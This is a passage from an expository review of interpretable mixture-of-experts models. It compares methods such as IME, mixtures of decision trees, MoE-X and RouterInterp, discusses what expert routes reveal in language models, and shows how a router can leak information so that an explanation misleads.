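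For one prediction, the retail model with linear experts gives a formula with 30 weights. Explaining why that formula applied is harder, because the router compares 20 scores, each based on 30 features and 20 past errors. In total, the router has 1,000 weights and the experts have 600, not counting constants. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that this may make IME harder to interpret than a single readable model. They suggest using fewer experts where readability matters, but accuracy on the retail data kept improving up to 20 soft trees or 40 linear experts.

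The experts can also be large. The electricity model printed above used three past readings, but the models in the accuracy comparison used 336 readings and ten experts. Even with one weight per reading in each expert, that comes to 3,360 weights. The soft trees on the retail data were five levels deep, which allows up to 31 questions per tree. In the usual design, each question uses a weighted combination of all the features. A person can inspect any of these numbers, but probably can't keep the whole model in mind.

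*Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues, 2022) sets stricter limits. It recommends fewer than ten shallow trees and uses only one tree per prediction, because a combination of trees is hard to understand. The router is linear and can be restricted to two features, which lets the user plot it and see which tree covers which region.

The linear router also makes up for a weakness of ordinary decision trees, which split on one feature at a time. A tree can only approximate a slanted boundary, such as age + miles = 15, with a staircase of many splits. A linear router can represent that boundary directly and leave simpler splits to the trees.

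Training alternates between the trees and the router. Suppose the router gives three trees weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for one case, and the trees assign probabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct class. Multiplying each pair and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives targets of about 0.75, 0.19 and 0.05. The method then adjusts the router toward those targets, trains the trees again with the new weights, and repeats. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues report that the method outperforms single trees and random forests of similar complexity.

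Decision trees suit some data poorly, however many the model has. Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore let the router choose among decision trees and two other kinds of model. A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates classes with a flat boundary, and quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) draws a curved boundary based on how the cases in each class spread out. The table compares accuracy in percent on six real datasets, with trees limited to three levels in both mixtures. The last column shows how often each kind of expert had the highest gate weight.

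| Dataset | Random forest | Mixture of trees | Mixed experts | Tree / SVM / QDA (% of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym (choosing actions in a simulation) | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Adult (income) | 79 | 85 | 84 | 8 / 90 / 2 |
| Breast cancer | 94 | 93 | 92 | 53 / 0 / 47 |
| Wine | 99 | 92 | 94 | 50 / 0 / 50 |
| Sonar signals | 80 | 72 | 73 | 33 / 0 / 67 |
| Rice varieties | 92 | 92 | 92 | 42 / 24 / 34 |

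Adding more kinds of experts made little difference to accuracy on these datasets, and random forests were still much more accurate on wine and sonar. The last column may be more useful. If a tree handles every Gym case, an engineer could replace the mixture with that one tree. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest reading such dominance as a sign that a simpler model is enough, but they also say that nobody yet has a principled way to distinguish it from a training failure.

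Two details complicate the comparison. The routing is soft, so the expert with the highest gate weight isn't always the whole explanation. When one kind of expert handles more than 90 percent of cases, as on Gym and Adult, the researchers also train that expert alone and report the higher accuracy. They didn't test the explanations on people.

### Carving readable experts out of a black box

Linear formulas and trees work poorly on images, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) start from an already trained image network. They train detectors that convert its internal representation into named concepts, such as "grey legs" or "solid belly pattern". The experts then use only these concepts.

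The method, called "route, interpret, repeat", extracts one expert at a time:

1. A selector, which is a small router, decides from the concepts whether an image goes to the new expert or moves on.
2. The expert learns to imitate the black box on the images it receives. It explains each answer with a logical rule that joins concepts with "and", "or" and "not".
3. The last layers of the black box are retrained on the difference between its output and the expert's, with a focus on the images that moved on. This produces the black box for the next round.

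The rounds continue until the experts cover at least 90 percent of the images or the accuracy of the remaining black box falls below 70 percent. To classify an image, the model tries the selectors in order and stops at the first one that accepts it. If none does, the final black box, called the residual, makes the prediction.

Different experts can then explain the same class in different ways. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert's rules use a solid belly pattern, another's a multicolored back, and another's grey legs. A single readable model gave every warbler the same generic rule.

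The researchers set a minimum share of the images for each successive expert. The table shows these targets and the share of test images that all the experts covered together. Performance is percent accuracy for the bird and animal images, and AUC times 100 for the medical images. ResNet-101 and the vision transformer are two types of image network.

| Images and original network | Target per expert, in order (%) | Covered in total (%) | Original network, all images | Experts, covered images | Experts plus residual, all images |
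|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-101 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| Birds, vision transformer | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 95 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Animals, ResNet-101 | 40, 35, 35, 25 | 91 | 89 | 87 | 86 |
| Animals, vision transformer | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 94 | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| Skin lesions | 40, 20, 20, 20, 10, 10 | 90 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Chest X-rays, fluid around the lungs | 60, 20, 15 | 98 | 91 | 87 | 86 |

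The targets in most of the lists add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't be separate shares of the data. Presumably the selectors overlap, and an image that two of them would accept goes to the earlier expert.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts don't compromise the original network's performance. But the experts' scores leave out the 2 to 10 percent of images that no expert accepted, while the original network's scores include them. Over all images, the new system is 2 to 5 points worse.

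The rules aren't always short either. With ResNet-101, the sixth bird expert used 105 of the 108 available concepts, too many for a person to realistically check. The corresponding expert from the vision transformer used 25. The concepts also come from a neural network, and the method accepts any concept detector that scores at least 70 percent on validation data. A rule can therefore describe the expert's reasoning exactly and still cite grey legs on a bird that doesn't have grey legs.

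Readable concepts do let a person correct such mistakes. When the researchers replaced 20 detected concepts with their true values in the cases handled by the last two bird experts, accuracy rose from 91 to 96 percent. The rules also exposed a fault in a network that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds. One rule included "forest" for a waterbird the network had misclassified as a landbird, and the researchers then retrained the network to ignore backgrounds.

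The images left for the residual are the hardest ones. For birds with ResNet-101, the rounded figures in the table imply that the residual classified very roughly two thirds of its images correctly, while the experts classified 86 percent of theirs correctly. The original network also did poorly on the residual's images. Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich (2023) found the same pattern in *Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning*, a follow-up on five conditions visible in chest X-rays, where four or five experts covered 90 to 97 percent of the test cases. When the researchers moved the system to X-rays from another source, they transferred only the first three experts, because the later ones covered harder cases.

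If a scan reaches the residual, a doctor has a reason to look more closely, because the system has no readable explanation for its answer and the answer is also more likely to be wrong.

The retail model is less encouraging, because its black box handled more than half of the cases and was badly needed there. On those cases, a separate neural network had an error of 570, compared with 1,292 for a single soft tree. On the cases that went to readable experts, the tree did slightly better than the network, with an error of 92 compared with 121. Some of these easy cases could be days when the store was closed and sold nothing. A store manager would therefore get a readable explanation for the easy forecasts, but not for most of the ones worth asking about.

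## What does the route reveal when subnetworks learn their own roles?

Most mixtures of experts, unlike InterpretCC and IME, are not designed to be interpretable. Their experts start out as similar networks, and training determines which inputs each one handles. Any label a researcher gives an expert is an after-the-fact explanation, and it can be wrong even when the route correctly shows which expert handled an input.

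### Flowers, sea animals and cockroaches

Experts are easiest to label when the router chooses once for the whole image. In *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability*, Pavlitska, Hubschneider and colleagues (2022) built such a model from ResNet-18, an image network with four successive blocks, by replacing one block with four experts and a router that picks two of them. The model learned to sort images from the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes.

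To find out what each expert handled, the researchers looked at which classes gave it the highest gate weights. The table shows the top five classes for each expert in the last of the four blocks.

| Expert | Classes and gate weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | mountain 0.86, dolphin 0.86, shark 0.80, sea 0.79, whale 0.79 |
| 2 | leopard 0.78, forest 0.75, porcupine 0.72, tiger 0.64, mushroom 0.63 |
| 3 | poppy 0.80, orange 0.79, rose 0.76, tulip 0.71, sunflower 0.71 |
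| 4 | chair 0.85, cockroach 0.85, telephone 0.65, lamp 0.64, bottle 0.63 |

Pavlitska and colleagues describe recurring groups such as flowers, marine animals, trees and furniture. Nobody gave the model these groups, and similar ones appeared with different routers and load-balancing methods. The names are only approximate, since the marine animal group includes a mountain and the furniture group includes a cockroach. Expert 1 may instead handle large areas of blue, and expert 4 may handle single objects on a plain background. When the experts were in the first block, the router sorted images mainly by their dominant color and sent dolphins and skyscrapers to the same expert.

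The researchers also ran each expert alone and measured its accuracy on every class. In the model from the table, an expert's accuracy on a class had a correlation of 0.87 with the weight it received for that class. Like the similar test of group routing, this shows that the router tends to give experts more weight on the classes they classify more accurately, but not how this pattern arose. Using experts reduced accuracy only slightly, from 72.6 percent in the original network to 72.0 percent in this model.

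In a second experiment, on finding objects in photographs, the experts divided the work by object size. One expert received 66 percent of the routing weight at the finest image scale and almost none at the two coarsest. But this detector processes each scale separately, and the router chooses again for each one, so the route mostly shows which scale the detector was working on, which an engineer already knows. Starting the experts from trained weights raised the detection score from 33.5 to 35.1, about the same as the original detector's 35.0, but made their roles less distinct.

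### From punctuation to tasks

Early studies of language models found much simpler roles. Besides the expert for "a" in the 2017 model, Pavlitska and colleagues list later reports of experts for numbers, abbreviations, punctuation, conjunctions and proper nouns. One multilingual model had no experts for particular languages. These findings came from inspecting the tokens each expert received, which can miss the influence of context.

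Researchers have since proposed many other measures, such as how similar the experts' outputs are or how much worse a model becomes without its most-used experts. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) notes that specialization is still hard to measure in models trained on real text and that the newer metrics are hard to interpret. For example, three studies from 2026 examine some of the same models but reach very different conclusions about whether a person can understand the experts.

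### One label per expert

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) is the most optimistic of the three. Herbst and colleagues began with neurons, the individual numbers an expert computes on the way to its output. In an ordinary network, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to name. They collected examples of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, and trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from a few neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, it tracks that concept fairly cleanly.

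They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Neurons in mixtures of experts scored higher than neurons in ordinary networks in comparisons among 12 models, on a scale where a perfect classifier scores 1. The gap was largest when the classifier could use only one neuron. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, scored higher than an ordinary network from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Sparser routing was also associated with higher scores. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6 percent.

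Two details of the method favor the mixtures. The researchers reported the best expert in the best layer, and a mixture of experts has many more candidates than an ordinary network. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it. If 95 percent of those tokens showed the concept, a classifier that always answered yes would score 0.97. Unless the researchers rebalanced the examples after this filtering, some of the advantage may come from the router's sorting rather than from cleaner neurons.

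Herbst and colleagues then labeled whole experts in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3 and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. For each expert, they found the passages in which it had the most influence, measured as its gate weight times the length of its output vector. This measure avoids the problem in the used-car example, where a subnetwork with a tiny gate weight added a lot to the estimate. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then wrote a one-sentence label based on the expert's top 20 passages and the words that the expert made more likely.

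Some of the experts turned out to have surprisingly narrow roles:

| Model and layer | What the expert handles |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Word endings in chemistry and biology, such as "-amine" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Patents and legal citations |
| OLMoE, layer 14 | Rules of role-playing games |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| ERNIE, layer 15 | Likely continuations after words such as "and" and "or" |
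| Qwen3, layer 44 | Provinces, counties and districts of Iran |

The researchers conclude that most experts carry out a particular task in a particular kind of text, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They call these task experts, to distinguish them from specialists in a broad subject and simple detectors of particular tokens.

Each label was tested by having a language model classify twenty passages as fitting the label or not. The labeled expert was active in ten of them, and other experts were active in the other ten. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9, compared with 0.67 for a label vague enough to fit every passage.

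The researchers also tested the labels on new sentences written to match them. For an expert thought to complete common phrases, they might use "the elephant in the room", with "the" as the trigger and "room" as the target. They checked whether the expert ran at the trigger and how its contribution to the target ranked among all experts in the layer. They tested 30 experts in OLMoE this way, with 20 sentences each. In most cases the expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive 80 percent of the time.

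These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts for each token and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and makes the target more likely is in the top eight. An average expert is inactive for 87.5 percent of all tokens, so being inactive for 80 percent of the unrelated sentences is unremarkable. The useful evidence is the contrast with the sentences that matched the experts' labels, on which the same experts ran consistently.

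The claim that experts perform narrow tasks also rests on a comparison of fine and coarse categories. Herbst and colleagues sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters of similar words. They then scored how much the clusters each expert promoted differed from the average for its layer, from 0 (no difference) to 1. In late layers, the experts looked far more distinctive with 5,000 clusters than with 10.

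However, merging categories generally hides differences. Suppose an expert promotes only words about bees, in a layer that promotes bees and wasps equally. The expert stands out if bees and wasps are separate clusters, but not if both fall in one "insects" cluster. Almost any expert would therefore look more specialized with finer clusters. The size of the gap may still be informative, but its direction alone doesn't settle the question.

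### Many features per expert

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, based partly on the same model. Text contains far more kinds of material than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. They argue that these are mostly unrelated, rather than related topics such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, which the label "medicine" would cover. They call this superposed specialization. Their main reason is that two skills can share an expert without interfering with each other if the model rarely needs both at once.

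The study used sparse autoencoders to see what an expert responds to. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a token's hidden state (the list of numbers that represents the token at a given layer) as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning, such as "names of electronic components". For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that runs 4 of 32 experts per layer, the list had 131,072 features, of which about 64 or 128 were active for each token.

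RouterInterp is a method for finding the features that get an expert chosen. Suppose an expert in gpt-oss-20b has a score of 3.1, and the cutoff, which is the fourth-highest score among the other experts, is 2.8. The expert runs because its score is 0.3 above the cutoff. If one feature contributes 0.5 to that margin, removing the feature would keep the expert from running. RouterInterp estimates these contributions over many tokens and assigns each feature to at most one expert.

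Lasy and colleagues then grouped similar feature descriptions into about 50 topic clusters and counted how many clusters the top 20 features of each expert fell into. If an expert handled one coherent subject, its features should all fall into one cluster. Features picked at random would fall into about 16.6. The experts averaged 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b.

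The experts are therefore about a third of the way from random to perfectly coherent. The researchers count this as evidence for superposed specialization, and it does rule out the idea that each expert handles one narrow topic. But a single cluster is a strict standard when there are 50, because a subject as broad as medicine could easily span several.

Other results support the same conclusion. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, simple classifiers predicted the router's choices with an F1 score of 0.79 when they could use 128 features per token, but only 0.28 when they could use one. A table of the words each expert usually receives scored 0.37. The researchers also ran text from 16 sources, such as scientific papers and code, through the model. A few experts received far more of one source than its share of the text, but most received each source roughly in proportion.

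Finally, RouterInterp turns an expert's top 45 features into a written description. For each feature, a language model sees passages in which the feature was active, some where the expert ran and some where it didn't. To score the description, another language model uses it to find, among 100 passages, the 15 in which the expert ran. The table compares RouterInterp's average F1 scores with those of two other methods. Accepting every passage would give an F1 score of 0.26.

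| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Words the expert most often receives | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Passages with the most influence (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| Features (RouterInterp) | 0.492 | 0.602 |

Two people also judged 150 of the examples from gpt-oss-20b. They agreed with each other 81 percent of the time and with the language model 86 percent of the time, so the automatic scoring seems about as reliable as a person.

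The labels by Herbst and colleagues score above 0.8 in their own test but between 0.3 and 0.4 here, and much of this drop comes from differences between the tests. A label that accepts 80 percent of an expert's passages and wrongly accepts 20 percent of the others scores 0.80 on ten passages of each kind. If only 15 of 100 passages are the expert's, the same label accepts 12 correct and 17 wrong ones and scores 0.55. As Lasy and colleagues explain, the earlier test also used passages in which the expert was especially active, and its scoring instructions were more lenient. The comparison within the table is fairer because the results for all three methods use the same test.

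### One expert described in two ways

Lasy and colleagues print their description of one randomly selected expert, number 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. It lists four kinds of text:

- injuries and medical conditions, especially forms of the word "bruise"
- code, mathematics, scientific notation, legal citations and medical terms, including their punctuation
- the last parts of brand names and technical terms
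- electronic components such as diodes and resistors

An engineer who had seen only the passages about bruises might label this expert "injuries". The label and the list both predict that the expert will run on a sentence about a bruised face, but only the list predicts that it will run on a circuit description that mentions a diode.

The next table shows what this could mean in the test with 15 correct passages among 100. The counts are invented, but those for the list give a precision and recall close to the averages for RouterInterp's descriptions.

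| Description | Correct passages found | Wrong passages accepted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Injuries" | 4 of 15 | 2 of 85 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| List of four kinds | 10 of 15 | 11 of 85 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The short label is usually right when it predicts the expert, but it misses most cases. The list finds many more but also produces more false alarms.

The study gives average scores for each layer, not for single experts. In layer 12, descriptions based on features scored 0.465 or 0.456, depending on the autoencoder. Descriptions that a language model wrote from whole passages, without separating the features, scored 0.345. Across all the layers tested, the descriptions from whole passages had a recall of 0.81 but a precision of only 0.30. A single description can apparently be too broad, as these were, or too narrow, as "injuries" is.

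The list's second item could match almost any technical document, which probably causes many of the false alarms. The list also doesn't give readers a short way to say what the expert is for. Longer lists predict better, but the gains shrink. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description but only about 0.03 to its score.

### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, doubt that people should expect readable roles at all. Their argument starts from the router, which in most language models simply multiplies the hidden state by a matrix. Two tokens with nearly equal hidden states must then get nearly equal scores, and will usually go to the same experts. With P for the router's matrix and h₁ and h₂ for the two hidden states,

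‖P h₁ − P h₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

The bars around a difference denote its length, and ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any difference. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version that accounts for the directions in which the hidden states vary.

Similar scores don't imply similar hidden states. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, and the router uses the first as the score for expert A and the second as the score for expert B. The hidden states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) get the same scores, although their third numbers are far apart. The abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert usage, but the paper's own measurements on five models support only "sufficient", because similar hidden states reliably produced similar scores and dissimilar ones sometimes did too.

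Wang and colleagues conclude that specialization comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, not from the router. But training shapes both together, so it is hard to attribute specialization to either alone. The mathematics also doesn't rule out experts with interpretable roles. If medical texts had similar hidden states, a router of this kind could easily send them all to one expert.

Load balancing can affect what the route reveals. If all the hidden states have a large component in common, that component pushes every token toward the same experts, and a training penalty on uneven use then teaches the router to ignore it. The researchers found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, which they describe as trained with such a penalty, but not in Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts without one. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the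 penalty.

The case against readable roles rests on three experiments. For the first, the researchers took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions. They compared the experts that these solutions activated in three mixtures of experts. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 percent of the work, and then calculated how much two such sets overlap:

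overlap = experts in both sets / experts in at least one set

Solutions overlapped by about 60 percent both when different models answered the same question and when the same model answered different questions. Only repeated attempts by one model at one question overlapped much more.

An overlap of 60 percent is higher than it sounds. If one solution mainly uses experts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another uses 1, 2, 3 and 5, they share three of five experts, or 60 percent, even though each shares three quarters of its own main experts with the other. All 30 questions were competition mathematics, so even different questions covered the same subject. The experiment shows that how a model writes affects the route about as much as which problem it solves, which would be surprising only if experts specialized in particular problems.

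The second experiment compared the routes that pairs of related prompts took through a model called Ling-mini. One pair, for example, asked about the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. Each pair used nearly the same experts while the model read the prompts. While it wrote its answers, the experts stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompts' routes indicated which pairs would diverge. Explaining an answer from its route therefore requires recording the route while the model writes the answer, as well as while it reads the prompt.

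In the third, gpt-oss-20b read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. In the later layers, the model sent both texts to nearly the same experts, and their routes separated only when it began to answer the exam question. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late layers are already preparing the output, which gpt-oss-20b begins in much the same way whatever the prompt. An ERNIE model without a reasoning stage showed no comparable effect. Other researchers have found experts that serve nearly every domain, and Wang and colleagues think information common to all the hidden states may explain those too.

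The routes carried some information about a text's broad subject. Among 100 ordinary web texts and 100 mathematical ones, texts with similar hidden states tended to use similar experts, and texts from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states.

### What the three studies disagree about

Much of the dispute arises because the studies measure different things. Herbst and colleagues describe what an expert does where it has the most influence. Lasy and colleagues describe when the router chooses it, even if it adds very little. Wang and colleagues ask whether texts that a person would consider related use the same experts. An expert could have its strongest effect when it closes brackets in LaTeX and still run with little effect on thousands of unrelated tokens. And if many experts handle formatting and phrasing, two models that write up the same solution differently would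 naturally use different experts.

The studies disagree on whether one sentence can adequately describe an expert, and how often experts run is relevant evidence. An average expert runs for one token in eight in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, and for about one in 16 in Qwen3. In any ordinary collection of text, fewer than one token in 16 is about the districts of Iran, so the Qwen3 expert with that label must either run far less often than average or also handle much other text.

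The description by Lasy and colleagues is more useful for reading a route, because the route lists every expert that ran, not only the influential ones. In their test, the one-sentence labels for 19 percent of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored exactly zero. The kind of label that Herbst and colleagues produce is better for learning what an expert contributes when it is most active, though they recommend treating such labels as tentative because a short description can leave out important context.

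Wang and colleagues go further and argue that understanding experts is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which nobody yet knows how to do in general. RouterInterp's results suggest that this is too pessimistic in practice. Because the router is linear, features that correspond to directions in the hidden state are well suited to explaining its choices, and they predict many of them. But the explanation is no longer built in, because it requires training a second network for each layer and using a language model to write the descriptions. It is also still far from complete.

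It is also unclear whether sparser routing makes experts easier to understand, as Herbst and colleagues claim it does. Sparsity is evidently not the only factor, because OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b both run 12.5 percent of their experts, yet RouterInterp's descriptions work much better for OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues attribute this difference to OLMoE's simpler routing and to better autoencoders for OLMoE, which is the smaller model.

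### Training the experts to be readable

Engineers can train a model whose parts are easier to interpret, instead of interpreting a finished one. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* with a design called MoE-X. In small chess models, they found that neurons were easier to interpret when a layer had many of them and only a few were active at once. Rewriting the formula for a mixture of experts shows that it already comes close to such a layer.

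Each expert j computes a list of neuron values zⱼ and multiplies it by a matrix Wⱼ to get its output. With gate weights gⱼ, the layer computes

y = g₁W₁z₁ + g₂W₂z₂ + … + gₙWₙzₙ = Wz

Here W contains all the experts' matrices side by side, and z is one list of all their neuron values, each multiplied by its expert's gate weight. The mixture is therefore the same as one wide layer in which the neurons of every unused expert are zero. In the chess model, eight experts with 2,048 neurons each make a layer of 16,384 neurons. Two experts run at a time, so at most 4,096 neurons can be active.

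That is still too many for a person to read, so MoE-X makes two changes. First, it uses the ReLU function inside each expert, which replaces every negative value with zero, whereas the more common GELU function leaves most of those values slightly different from zero. This change alone reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to about 166.

The second change is to the router, which now prefers the experts that would activate the fewest neurons. Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of sparse routing, so MoE-X estimates the number. It treats an expert's weights as random draws from bell curves, which means that the neuron values before ReLU also follow a bell curve. If that curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected number of active neurons is

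2,048 × Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If μ/σ is −1 for one expert and −2 for another, the estimates are about 325 and 47 active neurons, and the router prefers the second expert. The resulting gate scores tracked the real number of active neurons closely, with a correlation beyond −0.95. Since the score depends on the expert's own weights, training can also raise it by making the expert sparser.

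The route in MoE-X therefore means something different from the route in an ordinary mixture. An expert runs because the router estimates that few of its neurons will activate on the token. Yang and colleagues hope that such an expert has detected something specific in the input, but the router doesn't check this.

Chess allows an unusually objective test because anyone can check what is on the board. The researchers trained models on 16 million games in written notation and looked for neurons that track properties of the board. Coverage is the F1 score of the best neuron for each property, averaged over all properties. Reconstruction measures how well one can recover the board state from the neurons. All the models in the table use the same number of parameters per prediction and had almost the same prediction error.

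| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, a mixture with many small experts (better of two versions) | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard mixture, eight experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Standard mixture with the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Standard mixture with ReLU only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the improvement over the standard mixture comes from ReLU. Adding the new router to ReLU raises each score by only about 0.01. Monet's designers intended each expert to have a single meaning, but Monet's neurons scored below those of the ordinary network. This is further evidence that more and smaller experts are not always easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues suspect that the way Monet combines its experts prevents them from working independently.

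The language version of MoE-X was trained on web text in a small and a medium size. On the OpenWebText collection, the small version had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for the ordinary model GPT-2 Small and 18.4 for a standard mixture of experts. The medium version had a perplexity of 14.8, compared with 17.2 for GPT-2 and 15.4 for the standard mixture. Both mixtures had an advantage over GPT-2 because they used about 50 percent more parameters for each token.

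The researchers also had a language model describe 1,000 randomly selected neurons and use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. The small MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder applied to GPT-2, and the medium version did better. Inserting that autoencoder into GPT-2 Small raised the model's perplexity from 22.8 to 31.6 because the autoencoder's features left out some of the information the model used. MoE-X avoids this loss because its neurons are part of the model.

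These scores are for neurons, though, and a route lists experts. On a map that places similar neurons close together, Yang and colleagues saw distinct clusters for four of the chess model's eight experts. To learn what the model had detected about the board, a reader would still have to examine about 166 active neurons for a single character of the game in one layer.

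## Does the route account for the prediction?

Even a route with accurate labels may not explain a prediction, because the router itself can do part of the predicting. In Swamy and colleagues' example about regularity and video watching, the explanation includes the claim that "the model did not use any other aspects to make this prediction".

The design doesn't guarantee this. The router reads all the features, so its choice can carry information that no active subnetwork ever receives.

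### A router that decides by itself

An invented model predicts whether a student will pass a course. It has one subnetwork each for effort, regularity and quiz results. Suppose training has produced the following:

- The effort subnetwork predicts "fail" for every student.
- The regularity subnetwork predicts "pass" for every student.
- The router runs only the effort subnetwork if the student's quiz average is below 50 percent, and only the regularity subnetwork otherwise.

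The table shows what happens when one student's data change.

| Hours of work per week | Quiz average | Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | effort | fail |
| 20 | 40% | effort | fail |
| 2 | 60% | regularity | pass |

The explanation correctly lists the subnetwork that ran, but the quiz average determined the prediction. A teacher who acted on the explanation would tell the student to work longer hours, which wouldn't change the prediction.

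Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because the model is accurate as long as quiz results predict the outcome well. A penalty on long explanations doesn't help either, because this one is already as short as possible. Gate weights can leak information in the same way. If both subnetworks run, and one always outputs 0 for "fail" while the other always outputs 1 for "pass", weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give a 70 percent chance of passing, even though neither subnetwork uses any data about the student.

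A real model would probably leak less. Suppose 30 percent of all students fail, but 90 percent of those the router sends to the effort subnetwork fail. That subnetwork can learn to predict "fail" unless the effort features strongly suggest otherwise. Effort and quiz results then both influence the prediction, but the explanation lists only effort.

In Swamy's thesis, subnetworks were more accurate on the cases the router sent to them. This doesn't rule out a leak, because a leak would produce the same result. If the quiz average predicted the outcome perfectly, the effort subnetwork above would be right about every student it received and wrong about all the others.

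Feature gating has the same weakness. The discriminator could keep only the number of sessions for students who seem likely to fail and only the number of pauses for the rest. The second network could then base its prediction on which feature it receives and ignore that feature's value.

Other researchers had already described this leak in models that select their own evidence, such as text classifiers that pick out a few words and then use only those. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that training the selector and the predictor together allows the selection to encode the prediction. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) disputes that the selected words must be the explanation just because the classifier receives no others. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and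 Goldberg, 2021) adds that such an explanation can be technically correct and still mislead people, who assume that the model used the words as evidence.

Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that their own explanations could mislead, citing the last two papers. In such cases, they recommend using the explanations to audit the model and having a person step in.

### The same shortcut on handwritten digits

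Elazar and Taylor (2022), in *Implicit Mixture of Interpretable Experts for Global and Local Interpretability*, found almost exactly this failure in a trained model. They built a mixture of 16 experts to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Like one version of IME, it had a neural network as its router and linear formulas as its experts. Each expert had one weight per pixel for every digit, so they could draw the weights as pictures.

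Training the model only to be accurate and to keep its weights small left each expert predicting the same digit for every image. Background pixels in these images have the value −1, so a large negative weight on them raises a digit's score for almost any image, and each expert had such weights for just one digit. The router recognized the digit by itself and sent the image to an expert that always gave that answer. A user who asked why the model classified an image as a 3 would have received a complete, correct formula that did not explain the classification.

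To fix this, Elazar and Taylor gave every expert a second linear formula to predict whether the neural router will choose that expert. A training penalty that grows when the two differ pushes the neural router toward choices that a linear formula can reproduce. The experts then learned real distinctions, with one specializing in digits that slant left and another in digits that slant right.

The linear formulas can also replace the neural router completely. The table compares the accuracy of both versions in percent.

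| Number of experts | Neural router | Linear routers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.63 | 96.46 |
| 256 | 98.10 | 98.32 |
| 4,096 | 98.44 | 98.48 |
| 65,536 | 98.76 | 98.82 |
| Unlimited | 99.41 | – |

Linear routers don't reduce accuracy here, although that version blends up to eight experts for each image, which makes an individual prediction harder to interpret. The number of experts affects accuracy more. A person could inspect every expert in the 16-expert model, but it makes about six times as many errors as the model with no limit on experts, which Elazar and Taylor consider as accurate as an ordinary network.

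This experiment shows that the shortcut can arise in practice, even in a model with good accuracy. It doesn't show that IME or InterpretCC takes the same shortcut. The model that failed had none of IME's extra training terms, for instance. Elazar and Taylor noticed the shortcut by looking at the weights, which wouldn't work for a subnetwork as large as DistilBERT.

An engineer could test InterpretCC by giving the active subnetwork the features of a different student with the same route. If the predictions rarely changed, they would depend mostly on the route. The main experiments by Swamy and colleagues don't include a test like this.

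### A faithfulness score of 100

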